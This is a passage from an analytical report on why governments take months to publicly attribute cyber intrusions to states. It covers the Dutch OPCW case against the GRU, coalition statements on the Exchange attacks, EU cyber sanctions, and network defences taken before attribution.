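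Insurers have the same problem with data on company breaches. Marriott, the hotel chain, suffered a major breach in 2014 that became public only in 2018, so anyone counting 2014's incidents before then would have missed it. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, estimate what share of incidents become public within a given time, then divide the number reported so far by that share. For example, if 40% of incidents normally become public within a year, and 20 of last year's have been reported, the estimate for that year is about 50.

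The same correction would not work well for state attribution. Sangari and Dallal's method treats unreported incidents as late, so it assumes that nearly all of them will eventually become public. In the invented example, four of the ten intrusions are never attributed. It would be more accurate to report how many intrusions still have no named culprit after a given time, which in the example is seven after 4 months, five after a year and four after 41 months.

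To calculate a median lag across all intrusions, including those never publicly attributed, a researcher has to know how many there were. Governments do not publish a list of the intrusions they discover, and they may keep some entirely secret. Suppose a researcher knows of ten intrusions, and the government has named a state for six of them. If the government had also discovered three that it never disclosed, it would have named a state for only six out of thirteen. There would then be no median lag to report, because most of the intrusions would never receive a public attribution.

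## Why do governments wait when they already know?

On 13 April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russians in a car full of hacking equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. On 4 October, 174 days later, the Dutch government publicly blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

The Dutch hardly needed that long to work out who had sent the men. They seem to have spent the time finding out what else the team had done and building one failed hack into a larger case against the GRU. In other cases, governments have waited to protect their sources, prepare charges or penalties, or avoid upsetting negotiations. Some were also reluctant to condemn spying they do themselves.

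*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) reconstructs the OPCW case from press reports and official statements. The four men flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports on 10 April. The next day, as they began scouting the area in a rented car, British intelligence warned the Dutch of a possible "close access hack", in which hackers go near a building to get into its network. The Dutch stepped in two days later and seized phones, a computer and a Wi-Fi antenna. They also obtained a taxi receipt for a ride from the GRU's barracks to the airport in Moscow.

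The Netherlands deported the men the same day and made them leave their belongings behind, according to NL Times' *Dutch intelligence service stopped Russian hackers attacking OPCW*. Moscow therefore knew in April that the Dutch had caught its officers, while the secrecy kept this from the public. The OPCW (2018) said Dutch officials briefed its director-general on 4 October, though they may have told the organisation something earlier.

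All 174 days count as disclosure delay under the earlier formula, because the public learned of the operation and the state behind it on the same day. But identifying the state took little of that time, so the delay was mostly political.

Investigators still had work to do. Data on the seized laptop suggested that its users had hacked the World Anti-Doping Agency's computers in the Swiss city of Lausanne (DutchNews.nl, 2018). The laptop was also linked to Malaysia, which was helping to investigate the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. American prosecutors used some of the Dutch findings, according to Reuters' *Dutch government says it disrupted Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog* (2018), and announced charges against seven GRU officers on the day of the Dutch announcement.

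Egloff and Smeets say the Dutch also spent the six months deciding whether and how to go public, and helping Britain and the United States win other governments' support. According to the Dutch government's letter to parliament, the British ambassador attended the press conference in The Hague in place of a minister whose flight was cancelled.

The Dutch government probably stayed silent because secrecy was the default. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018) quotes the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, as saying that "normally we don't reveal this type of counter-intelligence operation". Without a reason to make an exception, the government might never have announced it. Fear of angering Russia explains the silence less well, because about six weeks after the Dutch caught the four officers, Dutch prosecutors publicly made a far graver accusation than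 attempted hacking. They identified a Russian military unit as the source of the missile that had killed all 298 people on flight MH17.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A public accusation can show hackers how investigators found them. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) quotes the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence as saying that almost all successful attributions have depended on mistakes hackers made in hiding themselves. Hackers who learn which mistake gave them away can stop making it. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) collects American and Chinese views, including Jon Bateman's list of twelve reasons for the United States not to accuse anyone, in rough order of importance. He ranks the loss of sources and methods second, after doubt about the culprit.

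This fear helped keep the United States from publicly blaming China for the OPM breach in 2015. The Dutch had much less to lose, because their evidence came from a car whose occupants already knew the Dutch had it. Egloff and Smeets point out that the Dutch government could hardly have presented its evidence so openly if it had learned of the operation by hacking the GRU. If anything in the case needed protecting, it was the source of the British warning.

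Agencies may also want to watch an intruder for longer. Hackers who think nobody has noticed them keep revealing their targets and tools, and the victim can feed them false information. Publicity can end these opportunities. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public disclosures did not deter the groups but did lead them to pause their operations. Governments seldom say that they delayed an accusation for this reason, so documented examples are scarce. In The Hague, two days passed between the British warning and the Dutch intervention, and the government later published a detailed account of the Russians' movements. The Dutch may have been watching the men during those two days, but that could not have lengthened the 174-day wait that followed.

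Criminal charges take time because prosecutors need evidence they can use in court, while ministers can rely on secret intelligence. Hackers stole the personal data of 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, but the United States did not charge four members of the Chinese military with the theft until early 2020. Even when the charges are ready, American courts can keep them sealed until the government wants to announce them. Eichensehr's dates for six cases show how long charges stay sealed.

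| Accused | Date of charges | Announced | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese officers, theft from US companies | 1 May 2014 | 19 May 2014 | 18 days |
| Russian FSB officers, Yahoo | 28 February 2017 | 15 March 2017 | 15 days |
| North Korean hacker | 8 June 2018 | September 2018 | about 3 months |
| GRU officers, OPCW and anti-doping agencies | 3 October 2018 | 4 October 2018 | 1 day |
| Hackers working for China's MSS | 17 December 2018 | 20 December 2018 | 3 days |
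| Chinese officers, Equifax | 28 January 2020 | 10 February 2020 | 13 days |

In five of the six cases, the finished charges stayed secret for less than three weeks. In the sixth, the secrecy did not delay the naming of North Korea, because the White House had already blamed the country for the WannaCry attack in December 2017. If criminal cases cause long delays, most of the delay must come while prosecutors are still gathering evidence, and the court papers do not show when that work began. The Dutch had no case of their own to prepare, because they expelled the four Russians instead of putting them on trial.

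Governments that accuse another state also face pressure to punish it. Eichensehr writes in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that this pressure may discourage them from accusing anyone. Ariel Levite and June Lee write in the Carnegie volume that Western officials often say a state was behind an intrusion without naming it, even when they are highly confident which one it was. Withholding the name gives them time to choose a response or try quiet diplomacy.

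In the SolarWinds case, officials prepared a punishment before making the full accusation. On 8 March 2021, White House press secretary Jen Psaki said the United States was prepared to take "a mix of actions seen and unseen" against Russia. The US government named the SVR and announced sanctions 38 days later.

Pressure to act can also lead a government to accuse another state. Bateman cites research that found the United States charged Iranian hackers in March 2016 largely in response to demands from the banks the hackers had attacked. A US senator had publicly blamed Iran three and a half years earlier.

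A government may time an attribution to suit its wider diplomacy. The United States announced its 2014 charges against Chinese officers while both countries were preparing for a presidential summit, and Egloff and Smeets say that this made cybersecurity a priority in the talks. When the national security adviser, Susan Rice, visited Beijing in August 2015, she discussed cybersecurity with the Chinese, but official statements did not mention their differences over hacking, according to Xu Manshu in the Levite and colleagues volume. The two presidents announced an agreement on commercial theft the next month. However, Lee's thesis found that relations with the accused state had no systematic effect on the timing of American attributions.

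Officials can also be reluctant to condemn the kind of spying their own agencies do. This partly explains the silence over OPM. An accusation could set a precedent for other countries to name American hackers. The Dutch and British faced a similar awkwardness over the OPCW because, as Egloff and Smeets note, the NSA had gained deep access to the United Nations' networks.

Staying silent is also risky, because other states may take silence as acceptance. A government can avoid this by objecting to an operation without calling it illegal. In April 2021, for example, the White House described the SolarWinds hack as harmful but, as Bateman points out, did not accuse Russia of breaking any international rule.

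### Weighing the reasons together

Egloff and Smeets offer a framework for deciding whether to tell the public, complain privately to the accused state or keep the finding within the government and its partners. They start with the government's goal, which might be to set rules for acceptable behaviour, deter other attacks, disrupt the hackers' work or help network defenders. It might also want to build ties with allies or improve the reputation of its own agencies. Four factors then make a public accusation easier or harder: intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation and the actions that could follow.

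The Dutch had strong intelligence reasons to go public in the OPCW case. They were certain who was responsible and had little to lose by showing their evidence. They also controlled the information, as nothing leaked for six months. Governments often lack that control in cyber cases because others may be tracking the same hackers. Canadian intelligence and the security firm Kaspersky, for example, both tracked a French espionage operation. With good evidence and no such competition, the Dutch could go public but had no urgent need to.

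The incident was not especially severe. The hackers had not got into the OPCW's network on that occasion, and they apparently wanted to gather information rather than destroy anything. That gave the Netherlands less reason to make a public accusation and could have made it harder to persuade other countries to join.

Russia's disputes with Britain and the Netherlands made the failed hack more important. The OPCW was testing samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain wanted other countries to respond to the poisoning, and the Netherlands was confronting Russia over MH17. The GRU had already tried to hack the OPCW, the British Foreign Office and a British laboratory remotely. By going public, the Dutch could present the operation in The Hague as part of an effort to undermine several investigations into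 Russia's conduct.

The wait also gave the three governments time to prepare what followed the announcement. Within a day, seventeen other states and two international organisations had made similar accusations or supported the Dutch, British and American action.

Egloff and Smeets explain persuasively why the Dutch announcement was worth making, but their framework cannot predict how long a government will wait, and they do not claim that it can. They do not weight the four considerations, so the framework could also have explained a decision to say nothing about a minor, failed hack. Their claim that international cooperation "undoubtedly influenced" the Dutch decision is plausible, but they base it on public sources, not records of the government's deliberations.

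### Is elapsed time the right measure?

In the chapter *Time*, Guitton argues that in national security cases it matters whether the circumstances are right for an accusation, not how many days have passed. This challenges the common belief that governments should speed up attribution so they can respond before the political situation changes. On Guitton's view, proposals to reduce the delay give too much weight to technical work and too little to politics.

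The history of American attribution partly supports him. In 2010 the deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, wrote that identifying an attacker might take months, if it was possible at all. In February 2015, Clapper told Congress that most hackers could no longer assume they could hide their identities. The long silence over OPM began only a few months later, and weak forensic work did not cause it.

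Elapsed time still matters under Guitton's argument. If a government uses an accusation to warn other victims or limit the damage from a theft, every week may matter, even when a later date would suit its diplomats better. It is also hard to test whether a government chose the right moment, because officials can defend almost any date afterwards. Some delays have nothing to do with strategy. In February 2018 the White House planned to join Britain in blaming Russia for NotPetya, a destructive attack that caused about $10 billion in damage. It postponed its statement because of a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, though both statements still came out on the same date.

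### Would publishing the evidence take longer?

Companies can accuse a state without waiting for the right diplomatic moment. In June 2016 CrowdStrike blamed the Russian government for hacking the US Democratic National Committee. Other companies soon agreed, but the US government did not publicly blame Russia until 7 October, almost four months after CrowdStrike. Eichensehr observes that companies are often faster than governments and publish more technical detail. They face less pressure to follow an accusation with sanctions or other penalties, and the publicity brings in business.

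Eichensehr sees an advantage in having many separate accusers, because none has to wait for the most hesitant. Others can then check the first accusation against their own evidence. But detailed company reports might make governments slower. She compares this with the supposed effect of television crime dramas on juries. People who get used to seeing detailed proof may expect more of it than governments want to publish.

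In her 2020 article, Eichensehr argues that international law should require governments to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate an accusation against a state. Governments now disagree about whether they must publish any. A United Nations group including the United States, Britain, China and Russia agreed in 2015 that such accusations "should be substantiated", but not on how much evidence this requires. American and British officials have since said that international law does not oblige them to disclose any. France and the Netherlands took the same position in 2019, a year after the Dutch had shown the press the Russians' passports and taxi receipt.

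Her standard would probably have added no time in the OPCW case, because the Dutch published far more than it would require. It could speed up some accusations if independent confirmation helped persuade allies. It would be harder to meet in cases like OPM, where much of the evidence was probably secret. Officials would have to find other evidence they could safely publish, or they might never make the accusation. They might also have to give up early, tentative statements, such as the first one about SolarWinds, unless they could support them publicly.

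Eichensehr accepts that the standard might reduce the number of accusations, but prefers a few credible ones to many poorly founded ones. Any average lag would then exclude the cases with the most secret evidence, as it does other intrusions that governments never attribute.

Governments can be slow to accuse a state even when they publish no evidence. In February 2020, Britain, the United States and others blamed the GRU for attacks on Georgian websites on 28 October 2019, 115 days earlier. According to Eichensehr, they gave no evidence for the accusation, although Britain said it was more than 95% certain.

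### The Chinese objection

Two Chinese contributors to the Levite and colleagues volume want governments to prove more before publicly accusing another state. Fan Yang, a specialist in international law at Xiamen University, objects to what he calls "ill-substantiated" accusations, which blame a state without adequate evidence or a sound legal argument connecting it to the hackers. He argues that they do little to deter attacks and gradually make the accused state more resentful. They also carry few risks for the accuser, because international law sets no clear consequences for a wrong accusation. He thinks a government should normally present a "clear and convincing" case, with enough evidence for others to check it.

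Fan Yang acknowledges that it is difficult to make an accusation that is both timely and backed by strong evidence. He says the right balance depends on the case, but that the difficulty does not excuse accusing without evidence. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, adds that the United States has much better access to information held by internet companies. A case that convinces Washington can therefore look deeply flawed from Beijing. Lu also sees a double standard in American complaints about espionage.

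An American reply in the volume's conclusion is that the Chinese government controls its networks closely enough to know whether an accusation is true, even if the Chinese public does not. On this view, Chinese officials also understand that no country would give away its best intelligence sources to prove a case. Bateman's research partly supports the American position. He found no US government attribution that later proved wrong, though he admits that nobody can fully confirm this without access to classified information.

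The reply is stronger against Beijing than against other doubters, because the Chinese government knows without American evidence whether it ordered an operation. A third country deciding whether to support sanctions does not know, and trusting an intelligence agency is a lot to ask of it. Eichensehr's standard would help that audience without requiring the accuser to reveal everything. She also notes that China and Russia have their own reasons to demand evidence, since publishing it could expose the sources used against them and discourage other accusations.

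Fan Yang proposes another change that would affect the lag more directly, requiring a government to consult the accused state confidentially, within a fixed time limit, before going public. The volume's joint recommendations include a voluntary version, in which the suspected state would investigate the complaint and report what it had done. If it did not cooperate in time, the accuser could go public. According to the recommendations, however, Washington is unlikely to accept this without credible assurances that Beijing would act on its complaints.

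A short, fixed period of private notice might add little to the total delay if the government used the time to prepare penalties or consult allies. The notice would be more useful if it led the accused state to stop the hacking, but that state may not even admit responsibility. Russia had known since April 2018 that the Dutch had caught its officers, and it still rejected the allegations in October.

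## Why do joint statements take months?

A government that wants allies to join it in accusing another state has to persuade each of them separately. The allies need to see some of the evidence, decide whether they believe it and whether to say so publicly, and agree on the wording. American officials spent months on this before blaming China on 19 July 2021 for the Exchange attacks, and the statements released that day still differed over what China had done.

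The European Union takes even longer to impose sanctions, because all 27 members have to agree and the people it sanctions can challenge the decision in court. It imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, 19 to 31 months after other governments had publicly named the culprits. But it took only 75 days to blame Russia for the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, so the number of members can't be the whole explanation.

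### From one state's finding to a shared text

The process usually starts when one country's agencies reach a conclusion. After the WannaCry malware locked about 230,000 computers in May 2017, the American and British signals intelligence agencies linked it to North Korean intelligence in June, but only with "moderate certainty". Their governments publicly blamed North Korea on 18 December, according to *Attribution* (Bendiek and Schulze, 2021), a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. The agencies probably spent some of those six months becoming more certain, so not all of that time can be counted as coordination.

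The agencies then have to clear their intelligence for partners to read, which usually means leaving out how they got it. EU members are reluctant to share even with each other because, as Bendiek and Schulze explain, a report can reveal a country's own defences and endanger its sources. The EU's intelligence centre, INTCEN, depends on what national agencies choose to send it.

Partners compare the claim with any evidence of their own. A partner that has none can only decide whether to trust the accuser. Only a few EU members, including Sweden, the Netherlands, Estonia, Austria, France and Germany, have the skills to attribute an attack and the will to share what they find. Checking takes time but can prevent mistakes. In 2015 investigators first attributed an attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde to Islamic State, and only later concluded that Russians had staged it to look that way.

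Each government also has to decide whether to join, and a joint statement can't be released until the slowest is ready. If each partner independently has a 90% chance of being ready within two months, ten partners will all be ready by then only about 35% of the time, and 27 partners about 6% of the time. In practice governments influence each other, so the odds are probably better, but adding members still tends to lengthen the wait.

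The last step is to agree on a text and a date. *The 19th of July* (Soesanto, 2021) describes how the EU does this for a declaration, which its foreign policy chief makes on behalf of all the members. National officials first agree on the text in the Horizontal Working Party on Cyber Issues. The Council, where the member governments meet, then adopts it by a silent written procedure, in which a text passes if nobody objects. This is fairly quick, but a single government can hold out for softer words.

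### What each government said on 19 July 2021

The United States made its accusation alongside the other four Five Eyes countries, the EU, NATO and Japan. Dmitri Alperovitch, who heads the think tank Silverado, called the group an "impressive coalition" in comments to Defense One (2021). Norway published its own finding that day.

| Who | Whom they blamed for the Exchange attacks |
|---|---|
| United States | hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) |
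| Australia, Canada, Estonia | the MSS |
| United Kingdom, New Zealand | hackers backed by the Chinese state |
| European Union | nobody by name; activity "from the territory of China" |
| NATO | nobody; it acknowledged its members' accusations |
| Japan | did not mention the attacks |
| Norway | activity carried out "from China" |

Among the other Five Eyes countries, only Australia and Canada tied the Exchange attacks to the MSS, though Soesanto notes that Estonia did too. The day before the announcement, an American official had told reporters that the United States and its partners would formally attribute the attacks to hackers affiliated with the ministry. According to the UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern*, the NCSC was "almost certain" that a Chinese state-backed group had started the campaign, and thought it "highly likely" that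 Hafnium, the group Microsoft had named in March, was associated with the Chinese state. Britain also blamed the MSS that day, but for the activity of two other groups, APT40 and APT31.

Soesanto suggests that the five allies had different intelligence and different ideas of what the campaign was. Australia and Canada may have meant only Hafnium's original break-ins, while Britain and New Zealand may also have meant those by the other Chinese groups that followed. This is a guess from the wording, but it fits the trouble investigators had working out who had entered which server.

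The EU was much more cautious. The Council of the EU's *China* (2021) urged the Chinese authorities to investigate the activity and not to let hackers use their territory. This diplomatic formula, described earlier, implicates a government without alleging that it ordered anything. The EU did not mention Hafnium or the MSS. Reinhard Bütikofer, a Green member of the European Parliament, welcomed the declaration but called it "deplorable" that the EU's foreign policy chief could not agree with the American secretary of state on whom to blame (Bütikofer, in *Borrell statement / malicious cyber activities from China*).

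In its statement, NATO condemned malicious cyber activity in general, and on the Exchange intrusion it acknowledged "national statements by Allies" blaming China. It called on all states, "including China", to meet their obligations, and offered Beijing a constructive dialogue. American officials told reporters that NATO was condemning Chinese cyber activity for the first time, but the text hardly supports this.

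Japan's statement went further than the table suggests, because it was the first time the government had published its own assessment of a Chinese hacking group. It judged it highly likely that the Chinese government was behind APT40. Japan may have left out Exchange because the flaws barely affected the country. One count that March found 194 vulnerable servers in Japan, out of about 167,000 worldwide.

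The partners also had different priorities. The White House put China's use of criminal contract hackers at the top of its statement, but Soesanto found that only Australia expressed serious concern about it. European governments cared more about APT31, which had attacked political institutions in several of their countries. The EU and Britain named that group, but the other four Five Eyes governments did not.

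### How long did the recruiting take?

American officials said the most important reason for the delay in attributing the Exchange intrusion was the search for allies to join the statement. They did not say when that search began, but three dates give some idea.

Prosecutors filed charges against four MSS hackers on 28 May and kept the charges secret until the Justice Department announced them on 19 July, 52 days later. In five of the six earlier cases for which Eichensehr gives dates, the secrecy lasted less than three weeks. The longer delay suggests that Washington was holding the charges for the joint announcement. But prosecutors sometimes keep charges sealed in the hope of an arrest, and these charges concerned a different campaign.

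NATO members probably discussed China's behaviour while preparing for their summit on 14 June. The EU's working party probably took up the declaration between 28 June and 13 July, judging by its agendas. If so, the EU's formal procedure took at most the last three weeks of the 139 days between Microsoft's disclosure and the announcement, and the EU's rules do not explain most of the wait, although informal talks must have begun earlier.

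The United States went ahead before every country had joined. When a reporter asked whether any country had refused, the official on the White House call avoided the question and said that more were expected to join "in the coming weeks".

Soesanto thinks Washington used the Exchange attacks to get its allies' attention but cared more about APT40, on which it had better evidence. He points out that the White House dealt with Exchange last and most briefly, and announced no charges over it. His theory would explain why the EU mentioned APT40, a group with little known activity in Europe. The theory is speculative, since he worked from published texts and official Twitter accounts. But the American announcement did combine three subjects, and each extra subject gave the partners more to check and negotiate.

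### Five slow cases in the European Union

Bendiek and Schulze studied the five incidents behind the EU's first cyber sanctions. NotPetya was disguised as ransomware but permanently destroyed data, mainly in Ukraine, and spread to companies around the world. In Operation Cloud Hopper, Chinese hackers broke into firms that run other companies' computer systems and moved from there into the customers' networks. In the Bundestag hack, intruders took at least 16 gigabytes of data from the German parliament.

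| Case | Attack | Public naming | EU sanctions | Naming to sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | May 2017 | December 2017, US and UK | 30 July 2020 | 31 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018, Five Eyes | 30 July 2020 | 29 months |
| Cloud Hopper | from 2016 | December 2018, US | 30 July 2020 | 19 months |
| OPCW | April 2018 | October 2018, Netherlands | 30 July 2020 | 22 months |
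| Bundestag | April 2015 | autumn 2018, German government | 22 October 2020 | about 24 months |

The attribution date for the Bundestag intrusion is debatable. Hans-Georg Maaßen, the head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency, blamed the Russian state in 2016, about a year after the attack. His statement probably counts as the attribution under this report's definition. The German government as a whole did not endorse the finding until autumn 2018, when it said the probability bordered on certainty.

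Much of the delay comes from how the EU divides its powers. National governments are responsible for attribution, and EU bodies can only pool their information and coordinate a response. Sanctions require more steps than a declaration. Any member can propose them. The working party then examines the evidence with the Council's lawyers, asks INTCEN about its reliability and forwards the case to a second committee. From there the case goes to the members' ambassadors and finally to the Council, which must decide unanimously.

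The evidence must also be strong enough to survive a challenge in the European Court of Justice. Under the EU's 2019 regulation, an attack must have a significant effect or, if it failed, a potentially significant one. The regulation lists factors such as the economic loss, the number of member states affected and the amount of data stolen. Such a case is difficult to prove from technical traces alone. In Cloud Hopper, for example, the hackers worked during Chinese office hours and used internet addresses in Tianjin, but Bendiek and Schulze regard clues like these as circumstantial.

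The EU relied heavily on the United States and Britain for better evidence. Its case against North Korea over WannaCry drew mainly on American information, including an indictment based on about 1,000 email and social media accounts. German investigators used American findings too. Since Brexit, Britain no longer shares intelligence through INTCEN, though it still does so directly with some members. But the EU sanctioned the Russian military unit behind NotPetya in July 2020, almost three months before the United States charged six of its officers.

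The EU was slow, as Bendiek and Schulze say, but the table makes its procedure look slower than it was. The EU had no legal means of imposing cyber sanctions until 17 May 2019, nearly 23 months into the 37 between NotPetya and the sanctions. The Council also announced the sanctions for four of the cases on one day, so they are closer to one 14-month decision than to four separate delays.

In the OPCW case, the Dutch had caught the hackers with their equipment and published the evidence, so neither weak proof nor dependence on American intelligence can explain the 22-month wait for sanctions. The lack of an EU sanctions law for cyberattacks explains the first seven months. The rest must be mostly due to procedure and politics, perhaps including a wish to announce the first sanctions together. EU leaders condemned the attack on the day the Dutch revealed it, so they could respond quickly when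 they only had to issue a statement.

The sanctions may not have been worth such a long wait. According to Bendiek and Schulze, the Russian intelligence officers listed in 2020 already faced the same travel bans and asset freezes under another set of EU sanctions.

### Why was Viasat so much faster?

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Customers in Ukraine and several EU countries lost their connections. The EU and the Five Eyes countries blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack, compared with nearly eight months for NotPetya.

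The attack was obvious at once, so investigators had no long period of hidden access to reconstruct. Russia also had a clear motive, because the Ukrainian military used the network. Investigators still needed technical proof, but they had fewer plausible culprits to rule out than in the Exchange attacks.

Politics mattered at least as much. In the summer of 2021, European governments were still trying to preserve a working relationship with China. By May 2022, they had imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and a cyber accusation could hardly make relations much worse. Even governments with no evidence of their own had little reason to object to the wording. The EU was also already punishing Russia for the war, so it needed only a declaration and did not have to build a separate sanctions case that would stand up in court.

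The same unanimity rule applied in all these cases, but it causes much longer delays when members disagree or fear the consequences. Even so, 75 days is a long time for a case with neither problem. American agencies, with no foreign partners to consult, took 23 days to issue their first, hedged statement about SolarWinds.

### Joint advisories

Governments can also name a state in a joint advisory, as 13 countries did over Salt Typhoon in August 2025. This should be quicker than a political statement, because cyber agencies write it for network defenders and do not have to agree on penalties or on whether the hacking broke international law. They work with technical evidence that they can often publish. An agency that isn't ready can leave its name off without blocking the others, whereas an EU declaration needs every member government to agree.

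The cases do not prove that advisories are faster. The agencies behind the Volt Typhoon advisory did not say when they had discovered the activity, and the Salt Typhoon advisory came out most of a year after the first press reports. An advisory also loses any speed advantage if officials hold it back for a political announcement. In July 2021 the American agencies published more than 50 Chinese hacking techniques on the same day as the joint accusation, because the White House wanted the two released together.

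The delay in publishing the attackers' techniques probably did little harm to the victims of the Exchange attacks. Britain's NCSC had already given tailored advice to more than 70 affected organisations, and Microsoft said that 92% of its customers had installed the fixes by the end of March. In other cases, defenders might need that information sooner.

### What has changed in the EU?

Bendiek and Schulze wanted the EU to adopt cyber sanctions by a qualified majority, so that one government could not block them. The EU revised its guidelines for responding to cyber attacks in 2023, but guidelines can't override the treaty's unanimity rule for sanctions, which still appears to be in place.

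Governments have changed their practice more than the rules. On 13 July 2026 the EU and Britain announced sanctions together and blamed the 16th Centre of Russia's FSB for the attack on Polish energy sites. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, said the two had never before aligned their measures ahead of an announcement, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026). In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office said Britain was making the accusation "together with EU member states". In 2021, by contrast, Britain mentioned the EU's declaration on China only in its background notes.

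The sanctions were also larger. The EU listed nine people and four entities, Help Net Security reported in *EU and UK blacklist Russia's cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026). That May, almost six years after the first sanctions, the whole list had contained only 19 people and seven entities, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*.

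The new approach was not obviously faster. The joint statement came 196 days after the 29 December 2025 attack in Poland, more than twice the wait after the Viasat attack, although the statement also covered many older operations. Sanctions on Chinese companies remain slow. In March 2026 the EU listed Integrity Technology Group for supplying products that hackers allegedly used to compromise more than 65,000 devices in 2022 and 2023 (Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* (2026)).

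The wording has become firmer, at least towards Russia. The EU said that the 16th Centre controlled several hacking groups, which was far more direct than its language about China in 2021. NATO "strongly" condemned Russia's cyber activities in a text reprinted in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, but it still only took note of what Britain and the EU had said about who was responsible.

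But which state is accused may explain this better than any reform. NATO had told Russia to stop its "reckless pattern of behaviour" as early as 2018, after the OPCW case. When the Czech government blamed China in May 2025, its partners credited Prague with the finding. The EU wrote that "Czechia determined" who was responsible, in a declaration reproduced in the Icelandic Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Cyber* (2025). NATO likewise recognised that the Czech government had made the attribution.

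### Is a coalition worth the wait?

An accusation is more convincing if several governments have investigated it separately, as some of the partners in July 2021 had. Norway reviewed its intelligence on the breach of its parliament and summoned the Chinese ambassador. Finland's security service had linked an attack on the Finnish parliament to APT31 that March. These findings supported the broader claim that China was hacking its partners, but they did not confirm that the MSS was behind the Exchange attacks.

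Australia, Canada and Estonia backed the American claim about the ministry, but it is not clear whether any of them had independent evidence. If ten governments rely on one agency's intelligence, their support shows that they trust the agency but adds no evidence. Joint statements seldom reveal how many signatories checked the claim, so a sceptical country should ask.

A coalition also makes it harder for the accused state to retaliate, and it can show that a rule has wide support. Bendiek and Schulze think the Five Eyes do this well because they speak at the same time and present more evidence. The EU is less convincing, since only six of its 27 members publicly reaffirmed the 2020 sanctions against Russia, and nine governments stayed silent on social media about the 2021 declaration on China. That silence is weak evidence of disagreement, because every member had let the declaration pass.

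Softer wording can bring in hesitant partners, but it can also weaken the message. Several of Washington's many supporters in the Exchange announcement did not accuse the Chinese government of carrying out the attacks, and the partners did not agree on any penalty. The day after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman attacked the accusations by the United States and its allies but did not mention the EU's declaration.

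A government can name the culprit when it is ready, without waiting for its partners, and invite them to follow. Germany announced its support for the American accusation over Cloud Hopper a day after it came out. Partners who want to join on the first day can save time by supporting the victim's finding without adopting it as their own, as they did in the Czech case. Neither method has the same effect as many governments making the same accusation at once, but both are probably better when the response is urgent. If the partners also want to impose EU sanctions, they can do that later.

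## What did governments do before they named anyone?

On 13 December 2020, the day the public learned of the SolarWinds campaign, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software. It formally blamed Russia's SVR 123 days later. In April 2021 the FBI deleted web shells from hundreds of Exchange servers, 97 days before the White House blamed China for the attacks.

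Governments can therefore respond quickly even when they are slow to name a state publicly. They can protect networks without knowing who attacked them. Once they have privately identified a state, they can warn it, threaten it or negotiate with it. They have to name a culprit publicly only for certain penalties, and even then the law may require them to name only a person or company rather than a state.

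### Protecting networks

CISA's emergency directive on SolarWinds, *ED 21-01*, called the hackers only "malicious actors". American law allows such a directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat to an agency's information security. The legal test is how dangerous the threat is, so CISA did not have to identify the hackers first.

CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately, because it knew of no other way to stop the attack. Agencies with the necessary expertise first had to copy the machines' memory for analysis. All of them had to report signs of a compromise by noon the next day. The order was the fifth emergency directive issued under powers that Congress granted in 2015, according to CISA (2020). It did not cover military or intelligence systems, and CISA could only urge companies to check their own networks.

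Identifying the hackers did not change the response much. On 6 January 2021, the day after American agencies called the hackers "likely Russian in origin", CISA issued new guidance that sorted agencies' networks into three categories, based on whether they had run the infected software and what the hackers had then done in them. CISA added the SVR's name to the directive on 15 April. A month later it was still publishing instructions for evicting the hackers, according to the update log in its *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*.

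The response to the Exchange attacks was slower but also came well before the attribution. By the end of March 2021, owners had removed web shells from thousands of computers, but hundreds of shells remained. With a court's approval, the FBI copied these and sent a command through each one that made the server delete it. The Justice Department (2021) said the shells belonged to "one early hacking group" but did not name the group or a country. The FBI needed technical attribution to tell that group's shells from others, but it did not need to name a state.

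The operation, which SC Media called "unprecedented", took place six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks. By then, some of the shells could have been in place for three months. The FBI did not fix the Exchange flaws or look for other malware, so the hackers may have kept access to some servers by other means.

*The Attribution Dividend* (2024), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), recommends that governments publish technical findings without waiting to decide whether to blame a state. It cites Switzerland, which described a breach of the defence company RUAG as the work of the group Turla and concentrated on the technical evidence. This approach can warn other victims sooner, but well-resourced hackers adapt. In January 2024, the United States took down a network of hijacked routers that the group Volt Typhoon used to hide its activity.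 That August, researchers reported that the group was using a zero-day in Versa Director, a program for managing networks, to spy on American internet providers. The takedown probably made spying harder for the group, since zero-days are scarce, but did not stop it.

### Negotiating with China in 2015

A government that has privately decided which state is responsible can put pressure on it without publishing the evidence. The best-known result of such pressure is the understanding that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property "for commercial advantage".

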